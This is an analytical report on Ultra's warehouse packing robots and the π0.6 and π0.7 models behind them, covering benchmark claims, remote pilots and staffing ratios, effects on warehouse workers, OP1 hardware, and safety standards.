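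On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failures. The task closest to Ultra's work was building cardboard boxes in a factory, where the robot folded a flat sheet into a box, labelled it and placed it in a crate. Each round of practice had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after one round but doubled after two. The robot then managed the folding and the labelling about 90% of the time within a ten-minute limit, which is very long for a pack station.

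Ultra's published results apparently do not include this kind of practice, since its staff described every version they tested as SFT. They do train on data from human interventions. Amin and colleagues found such corrections useful against large mistakes but doubted that they could fix everything. Taking over interrupts the robot's work, people do it inconsistently, and it does little for the robot's overall speed. Ultra's robots were slower than people in 2025, and corrections alone may not make them as fast.

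### Ultra's comparison of π0.5 and π0.6

The February 2026 account has two bar charts about Ultra's robots. The first shows that π0.6 had a higher success rate than π0.5 after both were fine-tuned. Its scale runs from 85% to 100%, so each model succeeded at least 85% of the time if both bars lie within that range. The second compares the throughput of two versions of π0.6, and the version with Ultra's recordings in its pre-training data was faster. That chart's scale runs from 125 to 175 items an hour. Ultra's staff described the direction of the changes but gave no figures for them.

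Because the chart's scale starts at 85%, a rise from 90% to 95% doubles the height of the bar, though the robot completes only about 6% more attempts. But that rise also halves the number of failures, which is what matters to the people who have to deal with them.

Ultra's staff also wrote that shorter packing times and higher success rates "compound". A simple model shows how:

items per hour = 3,600 ÷ (c + f × r)

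Here c is the number of seconds the robot needs for an item when all goes well, f is the share of items that go wrong, and r is the number of extra seconds each failure adds. With invented values of c = 20 and r = 40, a failure rate of 10% gives 150 items an hour, and 5% gives about 164. Fewer failures can therefore raise throughput by almost a tenth without the robot moving any faster.

Both charts have error bars for the 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. For a success rate p measured on n attempts, the usual approximation is

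p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% success rate would have a confidence interval of about 92% to 98% if it came from 200 attempts, and 94% to 96% if it came from 2,000. Publishing intervals is good practice, but Ultra did not publish the number of attempts or say whether it counted each order separately or averaged over shifts.

The intervals also cover only chance variation, not differences in the work the two models faced. Ultra had π0.5 first, so it may have tested the models in different months, when customers were shipping different goods. Meanwhile, its engineers had gathered more recordings for fine-tuning and could have improved the grippers or the camera positions. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate, and Ultra did not report whether it kept these conditions equal. Physical Intelligence also found that π0.6 does better than π0.5, so it is easy to believe that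 the new model helped, but the size of the gain is less certain.

### What counts as a success

Amin and colleagues stated what a robot had to do in each test, such as finishing the box and placing it on the stack in under 600 seconds. Ultra did not define success, so an attempt could be a single grasp, one item or a whole order. If a robot completes each of the eight steps at a pack station 98% of the time, and one failure spoils the order, it gets only 0.98⁸, or about 85%, of orders right. The same robot could therefore have a reported success rate of 98% or 85%, depending on whether Ultra counted steps or orders.

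It is also unclear how Ultra counted orders that a remote worker had to correct, since the customer gets the right parcel but the robot did not pack it alone. The account gives an autonomy rate of 96.4% for one filmed shift, meaning that the robot worked without intervention for that share of its operating time. This cannot be converted into a success rate without knowing how long each intervention lasted.

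For comparison, Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that commercial warehouse robots that pick up items and put them down elsewhere are over 99% reliable. At 165 items an hour, a 99% success rate would mean fewer than two failures an hour, and a 95% rate about eight. Packing an order is harder than moving an item, so a lower success rate would not be surprising, but someone has to handle the additional failures.

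### Following instructions and recovering from errors

Ultra's staff reported two other improvements with π0.6 but measured neither. The model followed written instructions more closely, which allowed Ultra to divide a job into smaller subtasks and combine them differently for different customers. One brand's orders might need "put the T-shirt in the mailer" followed by "add the thank-you card", and another's only the first. If the robot follows each instruction reliably, a new combination may need neither new training nor an engineer. A new movement, such as tying a ribbon, would presumably still need demonstrations.

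Ultra's staff reported that the model also had more ways of recovering from unusual situations and stuck to the one it had chosen "with higher commitment". A policy that calculates a new chunk every second can start to push a stuck mailer aside, then switch to lifting it, and finish neither. The mixed recordings in pre-training should provide a wider choice of recoveries. Ultra could have tested both observations by repeatedly setting up the same awkward situation for each model, but its staff reported only what they had noticed at customers' sites.

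### One item every 22 seconds

The most specific figure for Ultra's throughput is second-hand. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine said π0.6 handled 165 items an hour on Ultra's robots, or one about every 22 seconds. The 92% in the title refers to a laundry-folding robot from another company, Weave. Levine's figure fits the scale of Ultra's chart and probably describes the version of π0.6 with Ultra's data in pre-training.

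The rate of 165 items an hour is lower than the 200 packages an hour that Schwartz had mentioned about a year earlier, since each package contains at least one item. If the average order had two items, the robots would have packed only about 83 packages an hour. Yet Ultra's staff wrote that throughput had risen with each generation of the model. The simplest explanation is that the work had become harder since the bulk packing of early 2025. By 2026 the robots may have been packing more varied orders, with less help from other machines. Without a list of the items, nobody outside Ultra can tell how much the robots had improved.

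The daily figure from October 2026 fits the February account better. At 165 items an hour, a robot would need about six hours to pack the 1,000 items a day that Deutscher reported as Ultra's upper limit. That would be consistent with one shift that includes pauses for changing supplies and waiting for orders.

Ultra also gave no human rate for the same goods at the same bench, so the robots' speed can't be compared directly with a person's. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. If that applied here, a person would pack between 495 and 1,650 items an hour, or one every two to seven seconds. Those rates are implausible for scanning, bagging and labelling mixed orders by hand, though the lower one is possible for someone dropping identical items into a bagging machine. Either Ultra's robots were closer to human speed than most, or they did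 an easy version of the job. An afternoon's test in which a worker and a robot packed the same hundred orders with the same equipment would show how their speeds compare.

The account also leaves out how many robots and warehouses the figures come from. The staff mentioned only a fleet across the United States. The published figures could be an average over the whole fleet or the result from one robot at a well-organised customer, which would be much weaker evidence.

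### What Ultra's recordings added

The comparison of the two versions of π0.6 is the most informative part of the account, because both were the same generation of model and differed mainly in their data. A company of Ultra's size could hardly run this experiment by itself, since Physical Intelligence had to prepare one version with Ultra's recordings and one without. If the faster version reached 165 items an hour and the slower one at least 125, the gain was at most 32% and may have been much smaller.

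Any gain is interesting because Ultra fine-tuned both versions for packing. Fine-tuning is usually short and comes late in training, so the network adapts what it has already learned. Including packing data from the start can shape what the network learns to pick out of the images, such as the edge of a mailer or the slot of a printer. The other robots' recordings may then become more useful too. This explanation is plausible, but Ultra's chart can't confirm it, because the version with Ultra's data may simply have had more packing examples in total.

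Weave made the same comparison with its laundry-folding robots and published percentages. With Weave's recordings added to the pre-training of π0.6, the robot missed two or more grasps in a row 42% less often per load of laundry and needed half as many interventions. The effect is probably real, since two companies with different robots and tasks both saw an improvement. However, both chose to work with Physical Intelligence and appeared on its website, and Physical Intelligence might not have featured a partner whose data made no difference.

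The result supports Ultra's plan to improve its robots by deploying more of them. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, two months after Ultra's account, was designed to learn from a larger share of what robots record. Ai and colleagues trained the model on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, a mix that warehouse robots produce all day. They labeled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot runs, the labels are set to fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Without such labels, the network would average good and bad ways of doing a task. According to *pi models*, a set of notes on the π family, the model kept improving as data of mixed quality was added with labels, but got worse when the labels were missing.

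π0.7 can also take a picture of the next goal as part of its instructions. A second model generates the picture, for instance of the shirt with one sleeve folded in, which is easier to show than to describe. With these additions π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings at all, and did as well as experienced operators who were controlling that robot for the task for the first time. It also matched versions of π∗0.6 that had practised a single job, such as making espresso.

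According to the same notes, success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of robot and task. A pack station robot that fails at least one time in five would often need help from a remote worker, so Ultra would still have to record demonstrations before giving its robots a new kind of job.

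## Early 2026: the people who still do part of the work

When one of Ultra's robots gets stuck on an order, a person takes over remotely. In the account that Physical Intelligence published in February 2026, Ultra's staff said this "remote intervention team" makes sure that customers' orders come out right, and that its corrections become training data for the next version of the model. The staff also said that higher success rates had made the work less tiring for the team.

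Ultra has not described the system in detail, but its job advertisements fill in much of it. Suppose the robot is packing the T-shirt and the jar, and the two sides of the mailer stick together. The rest probably goes roughly like this:

1. The policy tries to part the sides, fails and tries again.
2. Somebody notices. In Ultra's *Pilot Operations Lead*, an undated advertisement for a manager of the remote workers, monitoring the policies in customers' warehouses is one of the pilots' main duties. Ultra has not said whether software also raises an alarm.
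3. A pilot takes control of the arms, opens the mailer and puts the items in.
4. The policy resumes, or the pilot finishes the order. Either way, the parcel leaves on time.
5. Ultra stores the recording. Its staff and outside companies then select, label and check recordings for training, work that Ultra's *Data Operations Lead* describes.

Some problems, such as an empty label roll or a jar that has rolled under the bench, need someone on site. Ultra's field technicians also monitor the robots' performance remotely and fix problems as they arise, according to Ultra's *Robotics Field Support Technician*.

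The corrections are valuable but few. If a robot needs help for 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, corrections make up about 10,000 of the 288,000 recorded time steps. They also become rarer as the robot improves, and at 99% autonomy the same shift would yield less than five minutes of them. Ultra would then need more robots, more unfamiliar goods or more recordings from its own laboratory to keep learning at the same rate.

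The system also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A stuck robot is easy to spot, but one that packs a medium T-shirt instead of a large looks as if it is working correctly, and the time counts as autonomous. A barcode scan should catch the wrong size, but it won't catch a missing thank-you card or a badly padded jar. Ultra has not published how often shoppers receive a wrong or damaged order.

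### Packing through a headset

Ultra's pilots control the robots in virtual reality. In a job ad for a lead developer of the control software, Ultra called teleoperation "key to our automation strategy" and named the headset as a Meta Quest 3, a consumer product. The robot's cameras send video to the headset, which tracks the pilot's movements. A program then calculates which joint angles would put the robot's gripper where the pilot's hand is, a method called inverse kinematics. The pilot watches the arms move on the video and adjusts.

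Any delay in this loop makes the work harder. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late and the gripper is moving at 50 centimetres a second, the gripper is ten centimetres beyond where the pilot sees it. The pilot can slow down, but then the order takes longer and the policy learns from the recording to move slowly. This may be why Ultra wanted a developer with experience in low-delay video, and why it expected better tools for the pilots to improve the quality of the data "drastically". It also asked for someone who knew how to keep operators from tiring.

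Ultra wants pilots who are very good at operating robots remotely. Its advertisement for a robot pilot in New York offered $65,000 to $90,000 a year plus shares and sought high-level experience in gaming, virtual reality, athletics or similar fields. The pilot would work in the headset for "extended sessions", look for faster ways to do each task, try out new capabilities with customers, and tell the engineers what they had learned. Warehouse experience was a plus but not required. Ultra says in *Robot Laboratory Manager* that its best teleoperators are avid gamers.

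The robot pilot advertisement describes a job more like a test driver's and does not mention rescuing robots in the middle of a customer's order. The pilots, who are paid $65,000 to $90,000, may well help the remote intervention team, but the advertisement does not establish that they staff it.

*Pilot Operations Lead* is better evidence on that question. There, Ultra uses the word "pilot" for a much larger group, which works for customers, records training data and watches the policies. The group had dozens of members, and Ultra planned to expand it to hundreds within a year. Outside contractors employed at least some of them. The new manager would oversee these suppliers and build up Ultra's own team alongside them. Ultra preferred someone who spoke Spanish and had run teams both in the United States and in "nearshore/offshore locations". The remote team therefore probably consists largely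 of contractors, some of them perhaps abroad. Ultra has not published what they earn.

Other companies have organised remote help in similar ways. Plus One Robotics, which makes vision systems for robots that pick up parcels, sells help from remote "crew chiefs" who can step in at any hour, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. During the pandemic, the online grocer Ocado had operators in Mexico and the Philippines guide its robot arms when the system had trouble with an unfamiliar item, as *No Hardhat Required* reported.

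Many of Ultra's pilots spend at least part of their time on robots that aren't working for a customer. Ultra advertised for a laboratory manager to work alone in the building from 1 to 9 a.m. for $25 to $33 an hour. The main task was to keep the robots and teleoperators working so that they could "farm data", as Ultra put it. The manager would repair cables, reset the test benches between sessions and write reports on the pilots' performance.

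### What 96.4% autonomy would mean for staffing

The 96.4% in the February 2026 account is the only autonomy rate that Ultra has published. It comes from a continuous video of a robot packing orders at a customer's site for a full shift. Ultra did not define the figure, but it most likely measured autonomy as a share of total time, as Weave did for its laundry-folding robots in the same account. If Ultra counted orders instead, the calculations below would also need the length of each intervention.

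Ultra did not give the length of the shift either. If it was eight hours, the robot needed help for about 17 minutes, or 3.6% of the shift. A pilot who did nothing else and never paused could cover at most 27 robots (1 ÷ 0.036).

In practice the number would be lower, because robots don't wait politely until the pilot is free. Let n be the number of robots and p the share of time for which each needs help. If the robots get into trouble independently of each other, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of them need help at a given moment:

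P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A single pilot can cope when k is 0 or 1. The chance that two or more robots need help at once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.036 and 10 robots, this is 1 − 0.693 − 0.259 = 0.048, or about 5% of the time. With 20 robots, it is 1 − 0.480 − 0.359 = 0.161, or about 16%.

The formula uses a fixed 3.6% for the share of time each robot needs help, which assumes that a pilot is always available. With only one pilot, any other robots that need help have to wait while the pilot deals with the first. A standard queueing model can estimate these waits. It assumes that problems arise at random and take varying times to fix, and that the pilot helps one robot at a time.

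| Robots for one pilot | Time when two or more need help | Share of its time that a robot spends waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 16% | 5% |
| 27 | 25% | 11% |

With 27 robots, about three would be idle in the queue on average. These numbers suggest that ten robots per pilot is comfortable, and 20 may be acceptable to a customer who isn't in a hurry.

A larger team can do better because chance fluctuations partly cancel out across many robots. If seven pilots share 100 robots, each covers about 14 robots instead of ten, but more than seven robots need help at once only about 3% of the time. This is a good reason for a company to run one remote team for all its customers rather than one for each warehouse.

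The real ratio could be worse, because the robots' problems are probably not independent. A faulty update to the model would affect every robot that runs it, and a network failure would stop all the robots in a building. If a brand launched a product in an awkward new box, several benches would have trouble in the same hour, quite possibly just before the carrier's truck leaves.

Short interventions are also inefficient. If the average one takes 20 seconds, 17 minutes of help means about 52 interventions in a shift. A pilot with ten robots would have to handle one almost every minute, each perhaps in a different warehouse with different goods and packing rules. If the pilot needs ten extra seconds each time to work out what has gone wrong, each intervention takes 50% longer, and the theoretical maximum falls from 27 robots to 18.

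### One good shift

An uncut video of a whole shift is much better evidence than the short clips robot makers usually publish, because Ultra couldn't edit out failures and the robot was packing real orders. But the video covers one robot at one site on one day, and Ultra chose the shift.

That choice can matter a lot. Suppose the robots averaged 93% autonomy, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between shifts. The best of 20 shifts would then typically reach almost 97%. A company could film 20 shifts, publish the best, and report a genuine figure of 96.4% that its customers would rarely see. At 93%, an eight-hour shift needs about 34 minutes of help, about twice as much as at 96.4%, and one pilot could cover at most 14 robots. There is no evidence that Ultra selected its shift this way. To rule it out, the company could publish the average over all its robots for a month, with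 the number of shifts and the range.

Ultra also didn't say what the robot packed during the shift or how fast it worked. A robot can reach a high autonomy rate by packing easy goods or working slowly, so a warehouse manager would want to know the autonomy rate, the type of goods and the packing speed for the same day.

For comparison, *Robotic Sort Putwall* by Ocado Intelligent Automation, Ocado's warehouse technology business, advertises a robot arm that sorts items into the compartments of a wall, with one order per compartment. The company claims "99.9% autonomous operation" but tells buyers to provide one human supervisor for every three or four robots, and it supplies remote piloting for rare exceptions.

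If 99.9% were a share of time and supervisors only rescued robots, one person could in theory look after 1,000 of them, so supervisors must spend most of their day on other things. Supervisors are apparently not the only staff. Ocado quotes up to 400 items an hour for each station and up to 650 for each worker. Three or four stations at full speed would handle 1,200 to 1,600 items an hour, which is the output of about two workers at 650 each. The workers who aren't supervising presumably load the goods and finish the orders.

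The ratio can't be applied directly to Ultra, whose robots do a different job and handle more of each order. But it suggests that an autonomy rate is a poor basis for estimating staff numbers. Somebody in the warehouse still has to bring the bins, refill the mailers and labels, and take the parcels away. Ultra hasn't published figures for this on-site work or for how many robots each remote pilot covers.

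### Why Ultra wants hundreds of pilots

Interventions alone do not easily explain the planned growth of the remote team. Roberts reported that by October 2026, Ultra's robots had packed more than half a million orders by the company's own count. Half a million orders would take 50 days for a fleet of 20 robots packing 500 a day each, or a fleet of 50 packing 200 a day each. With ten robots to a pilot, even the fleet of 50 would need only five pilots at a time, and Ultra already had dozens.

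Multiple shifts, days off and rapid growth in the fleet would explain some of the difference, and data collection in the laboratory would explain more. *Pilot Operations Lead* suggests another reason. Ultra wrote that it trains and certifies a group of pilots before each new installation, and that pilots deliver "immediate value to customers the moment we deploy". The manager would then introduce the AI policies "on a customer by customer basis" and track how widely they were used.

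A robot at a new site probably starts out largely under remote control. Pilots would pack the customer's orders through the headset, providing demonstrations with that customer's goods, and the policy would take over as it became good enough. Deutscher reported that the robots send their sensor data over the warehouse's network and that Ultra uses the data to improve its models, so the equipment for this process is in place.

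Another company, Tutor Intelligence, did the same with its first robot, which it placed at a perfume company in New Jersey and controlled entirely remotely. Co-founder Josh Gruenstein recalled in Automated Warehouse's *Tutor Intelligence gets Series A to scale warehouse robot fleet* that the robot was "0% autonomous". The data from such work later allowed Tutor to support a larger fleet.

Starting with human pilots is sensible because the customer gets packed orders from the first day, and Ultra gets paid while it collects recordings that it would otherwise have to stage in a laboratory. But it changes the meaning of some of the company's numbers, since a robot that is useful within hours may be useful because a skilled person is driving it. Ultra has not said how many of the half million orders its pilots packed, or how long a typical robot takes to get close to 96.4%.

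The number of pilots per robot would be the most useful figure Ultra could publish, because it would show how much the robots still depend on people. The robots are taking over the work if the team grows from dozens to hundreds while the fleet grows a hundredfold. If both grow at the same rate, Ultra is still partly a supplier of remote labor.

### The packers in the warehouse

Schwartz told The Next Next in 2025 that no customer had replaced any workers with Ultra's robots. He said the customers were all growing and used the robots in addition to their existing staff. Warehouse teams, he said, had responded overwhelmingly positively because they were behind nearly every day and wanted help. He had packed orders himself and found it exhausting. He thought some packing jobs would "probably" be lost in the long term, as happens whenever a cheaper process replaces a repetitive one, and he wanted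 society to put more effort into retraining.

The statement about replacement is plausible but weak evidence about jobs. Nobody outside the company has checked it, and Ultra had only a few robots in the field at the time, too few for anyone to have cut many positions. A warehouse with high turnover can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. A manager who used to book 20 temporary workers for a busy day can book 17, and the other three will not be counted as replaced. A customer who pays about one worker's wage for a robot will usually expect to hire fewer people than it otherwise would.

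A customer's own payroll doesn't show jobs lost at its competitors. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people than they would have otherwise. Firms that did not adopt robots lost jobs as their competitors took business from them. If packing works the same way, Schwartz could be right about all his customers even as packers at competing 3PLs lose work.

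*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared whole local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007 to capture both effects. One more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Both studies concern older robots, mainly in factories. Warehouse work grew quickly for years while robots spread through it, so the effect on packers could be quite different in size. The direction of Schwartz's long-term forecast fits the American result.

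The closest evidence on pace and injuries comes from Amazon. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared official injury records from the company's robotic and conventional fulfilment centres. Severe injuries were about 40% less common at the robotic centres, but less severe ones were about 77% more common. This is probably because the robots carry shelves to the workers. People walk and lift less, which prevents falls and other serious accidents, but they stand in one place and repeat the same movements faster.

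Ultra's robots take over a different part of the job, the standing and repetitive motion. A packer who moves to organising shelves, as some did at one of Ultra's customers, should have more variety and perhaps more lifting. A packer who stays at the bench gets the orders the robot can't pack, which are large, floppy or fragile. That job becomes harder if the manager keeps the hourly target that applied when easy orders were mixed in. The Amazon result doesn't show which of these effects will be larger. If Ultra or its customers named the sites, researchers could compare injury records from before and after a robot's arrival, since many American warehouses already have to report injuries to the federal safety regulator.

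Some of the repetitive work has moved to the pilots, who do the same task for long sessions under a system that certifies, scores and audits them. No study has yet measured how a year of packing parcels through a headset affects a person's eyes, neck and shoulders.

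## Spring 2026: the OP1 robot and its installation

Ultra calls the robot it now leases to warehouses the OP1 Operator. TAAFT's *OP1*, an entry in an online directory of AI products, dates the release to 15 April 2026. Ultra's job advertisements use the name but give no date. April is plausible, because the event organiser Deep Tech Week had described the OP1 on its site by 19 May. Ultra had robots in customers' warehouses more than a year earlier, so the date is probably when it introduced a standard model and a product name.

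Deutscher compares the OP1 to a humanoid robot attached to the end of a traditional robotic arm. The robot has a flat base with unpowered wheels. A large industrial arm on the base holds two smaller arms at its end, each with a gripper shaped like the prongs of a forklift. The large arm moves the small arms into position, and they handle the goods. This lets the robot pick up items from the floor or from a shelf 10 feet up, while keeping the small arms short enough to work at a bench.

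Stacking arms this way makes errors grow with distance. If a joint two metres from the gripper is off by a tenth of a degree, the gripper ends up 3.5 millimetres from where it should be, enough to miss the edge of a plastic mailer. A policy that works from camera images can correct for this while the arm moves.

Ultra apparently still buys the main components. Its undated job advertisement for a *Robotics Software Engineer* lists finding suppliers of arms, grippers and cameras among the duties.

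### How far the published figures can be trusted

TAAFT lists these specifications:

| Property | Listed figure |
|---|---|
| Floor space | 5 × 5 feet (1.5 × 1.5 metres) |
| Work area | up to 10 × 10 feet (3 × 3 metres) |
| Vertical reach | up to 10 feet (3 metres) |
| Payload | up to 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms) |
| Power | 120-volt outlet, 10 amps at most |
| Network | dedicated cable, 10 megabits a second |

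Deutscher's report agrees on the reach, the wall outlet and the network cable. Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026) repeats the floor space and the work area but puts the payload at 10 pounds for each arm, which would matter for a heavy box that needs both arms. It also describes the robot as bolted in place and, in the next paragraph, as standing on lockable wheels. Ultra's advertisements support the general design but give no measurements. Ultra's *Product Engineer* sums up the installation as "roll it up, plug it in, turn it on".

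Another directory entry, Humanoid.Guide's *Operator (OP1)*, is less reliable, and the site marks it "Not Verified". Its text describes a robot that plugs into the wall and never needs a battery swap, but its table lists two hours of running time per charge and a top speed of 3 kilometres an hour. Neither figure can apply to the OP1, which has no battery or driven wheels. The site compares humanoid robots, so somebody may have filled in a standard form with guesses. According to the entry, the OP1's network outputs joint positions ten times a second. That matches the rate the founders gave for their research arms in 2024, but the models Ultra has adopted since can work faster.

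### Wheels instead of legs

Legs would be of little use at a pack station. A walking robot needs motors, power and software just to stay upright, and it may fall onto the goods or a worker. Boston Dynamics similarly changed its mind about the design of a box-moving robot. Its earlier design, Handle, balanced on two wheels. According to Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics*, one engineer likened this to working in a warehouse on roller blades, because the constant turning slowed the robot down. In 2019 the team switched to Stretch, which has a sturdy wheeled base and looks more like an industrial robot.

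Ultra went further and left out the drive motors. An OP1 can't fetch an item from the next aisle, and people have to push it to another bench if the work moves. This matters little at a station that is busy all day, but it would matter more in a warehouse whose busiest bench changes every few hours.

The wheels are practical only because a trained policy controls the robot. At Voodoo, the founders' arm moved to positions planned in advance, so the printers had to stay exactly where they were. A robot that workers roll into place by hand will end up a few centimetres from its previous position. Its policy then has to locate the bin and the printer again from the camera images, which it can do if the training recordings include similar variation.

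Deutscher writes that the wheels lock to keep the robot from tipping over. Locks stop it from rolling away, but whether it tips depends mainly on its weight and width. If the large arm stands in the middle of the base and the wheels are at the edges, 2.5 feet from the centre, then a load held straight out at the edge of the work area is 5 feet from the centre and 2.5 feet beyond the wheels. The robot stays upright only if everything at that distance weighs less than the rest of the machine, with a margin for sudden stops. The base therefore has to be heavy, or the large arm has to stay fairly close to it.

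### A wall outlet instead of a battery

The electrical figures set a ceiling on the power the robot can use:

120 volts × 10 amps = 1,200 watts, or 1.2 kilowatts

1.2 kilowatts × 24 hours = 28.8 kilowatt-hours a day

Actual consumption should be well below this, since 10 amps is the peak. Lifting the goods takes almost none of the energy. Lifting a 10-pound parcel 10 feet off the floor takes about 130 joules, which 1.2 kilowatts supplies in a ninth of a second. Most of the energy goes into moving and holding up the robot's own arms and running its computer.

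The power limit still restricts how strong and fast the robot can be. Standard Bots, another robot maker, says its RO1, a single arm that can lift 18 kilograms, draws 25 to 1,500 watts. At full power, one such arm would exceed the limit for the whole OP1, which has three arms and a computer. Ultra's robot has to be lighter, slower or both, which is acceptable for packing T-shirts and cosmetics.

A battery would let the OP1 work away from outlets, but the robot stands at one bench for two shifts, so it would gain nothing from carrying one. It would also have to stop and charge. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that the household humanoid NEO runs for four hours on a charge. Running the OP1 at maximum power for that long would take 4.8 kilowatt-hours, and a lithium battery of that size weighs roughly 25 kilograms.

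The OP1 plugs into a standard outlet, but each robot needs a free circuit. American electricians normally allow up to 12 amps of continuous load on a 15-amp circuit. That is enough for one OP1 but not two, and a single robot leaves little capacity for a heat sealer. A row of four robots would therefore need about four circuits, and an old building may not have that many near the pack stations.

The network cable has a similar limit. Three cameras, each taking 30 colour pictures a second at the image size π0.6 uses, would produce about 430 megabits of raw data a second. The robot would have to compress its video to about a fortieth of that to send it through a 10-megabit connection, which would explain why the job advertisements mention video encoding. Ultra presumably prefers a cable to Wi-Fi because a cable's delay is steadier, which helps the remote pilots.

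### Prongs instead of suction cups

Many warehouse robots lift goods with suction. The lifting force equals the area of the cup multiplied by the difference in air pressure between the outside and the inside. A cup three centimetres across, with an internal pressure of half an atmosphere, can hold about 3.6 kilograms if the seal is perfect. The cup needs only one exposed surface, so it can lift a box from a tightly packed bin where fingers would not fit down the sides.

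Suction doesn't hold a loose T-shirt well because air flows through the cloth and the pressure difference disappears. The OP1's prongs can pinch the cloth or slide under it. The robot has two grippers, so it can hold a mailer open with one and put the shirt in with the other. Its listed payload is more than four times the 35-ounce limit of OSARO's bagging cell.

Prongs need space beside or beneath an item, so suction would more easily pick up a smooth, flat carton with no gap around it. Two stiff prongs also can't turn an object over the way a hand does, so the robot may have to put a jar down and pick it up again to find the barcode. Ultra doesn't seem committed to one tool, because it advertised for a *Senior Mechatronics Engineer* to design new grippers and tools for tasks that customers request.

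### Sorting, kitting and packing

According to Deutscher, the OP1 does three tasks: sorting mixed deliveries into bins, kitting, and packing. To pack an order, it puts the items in an envelope or a plastic bag, seals it and adds the shipping label. Deutscher doesn't mention boxes.

Sorting and kitting are mechanically the easier jobs, since the robot only has to pick items up and put them down elsewhere. But sorting mistakes can be expensive, because a wrong item in a parcel affects one shopper, while ten medium shirts in the bin for large ones can spoil ten orders unless a later scan catches them.

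In February 2026, Ultra's staff reported throughput and success rates for order packing. No comparable figures exist for the other two jobs, and Ultra does not specify which job its claim of up to 1,000 items a day refers to. Humanoid.Guide and Deep Tech Week both also list returns processing, which Ultra had set aside by spring 2025 and which Deutscher's later account leaves out.

One OP1 could in principle do all three jobs in turn if the shelf, the bins and the bench were within its reach. That would help a small warehouse, where deliveries arrive in the morning and most orders go out in the afternoon. Someone would still have to bring the goods to the robot.

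### From the sale to the first order

Ultra says it can install a robot in hours. Its advertisements describe a longer process, which probably goes like this:

1. **Study the work.** After a sale, an engineer meets the customer, records how its packers work and agrees on performance targets.
2. **Rebuild the station.** Ultra sets up a copy of the customer's bench in its Brooklyn laboratory, with samples of the products. Engineers design or 3D print any missing parts, and robot pilots help them time the work until it meets the targets, as Ultra's *Robotics Application Engineer* describes.
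3. **Position the robot.** At the warehouse, the team rolls the OP1 to the bench, so that the incoming bin, the mailers, the sealer and the label printer are all within reach.
4. **Lock the wheels.**
5. **Connect the cables.** One goes to the wall outlet and the other to the local network. The robot also needs each order's details, so its software has to work with the customer's.
6. **Adapt it to the procedure.** Staff arrange the written subtasks to match the customer's packing rules.
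7. **Test and hand over.** The robot packs trial orders, and Ultra trains the customer's employees to work with it. Remote monitoring starts.

The claimed installation time of a few hours can only cover the steps on site. This still helps the warehouse, which can keep using its bench while most of the preparation happens in Brooklyn. But a robot is unlikely to be packing the day after it is ordered. A second robot for the same job should take much less preparation than the first.

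Ultra describes its robots as "zero integration" on its Y Combinator profile. The phrase is fair if it means that nobody has to rebuild the warehouse or program each movement. But customers pay what Roberts calls an integration fee, and Ultra advertised for an engineer to build "the glue" between the robot and customers' systems. In its *Deployment Engineer* job listing, Ultra warns applicants that they may travel for three or four weeks a month during a run of installations, to install, upgrade and repair robots.

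Some of that travel may become unnecessary as the hardware matures. A second *Senior Mechatronics Engineer* advertisement, this one for the Ultra robot platform, describes a job turning "high-performing prototypes" into products ready for manufacturing and fixing faults that recur at customers' sites. It is undated and may refer to the machines that came before the OP1.

### Safety around the robot

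The OP1 works near people, who bring bins, refill mailers and pack at the next bench. The main international safety standard for such installations is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopted the revision the same year. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the goods and the surroundings. Ultra buys arms and builds them into a working station, so most of its obligations would come from Part 2. The standard is voluntary in the United States, but federal law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and inspectors can cite the standard as evidence of which hazards the industry recognises.

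The company that installs a robot has to assess and reduce the risks of the whole task. It can use a fence to keep people out, or sensors that stop the robot when someone enters. The 2025 revision also includes detailed rules for people and robots sharing a space, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

One is to slow or stop the robot before anybody can touch it. The necessary distance is roughly

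distance = person's speed × time to stop + robot's travel while stopping + a safety margin

Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and the gripper is moving at one metre a second, the person covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops and the gripper covers about 0.3. The robot must therefore begin stopping when they are 1.1 metres apart, plus the safety margin. This could happen often in a narrow aisle. If a worker passes once a minute and each pass stops the robot for five seconds, the robot loses about 8% of its shift.

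The other method is to limit the force of a collision. The guidance allows about 140 newtons, the weight of 14 kilograms, on a trapped hand. It also limits pressure, because the same force hurts far more from a thin prong than from a broad pad. The large arm makes this method harder, since a heavy arm has to move slowly to hit gently.

With either method, the functions that protect people must run on equipment of proven reliability. A separate safety controller must be able to stop the arms whatever the policy or a remote pilot commands, because a policy that usually avoids hands would not be enough. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, which are relevant to a robot that people control over a network.

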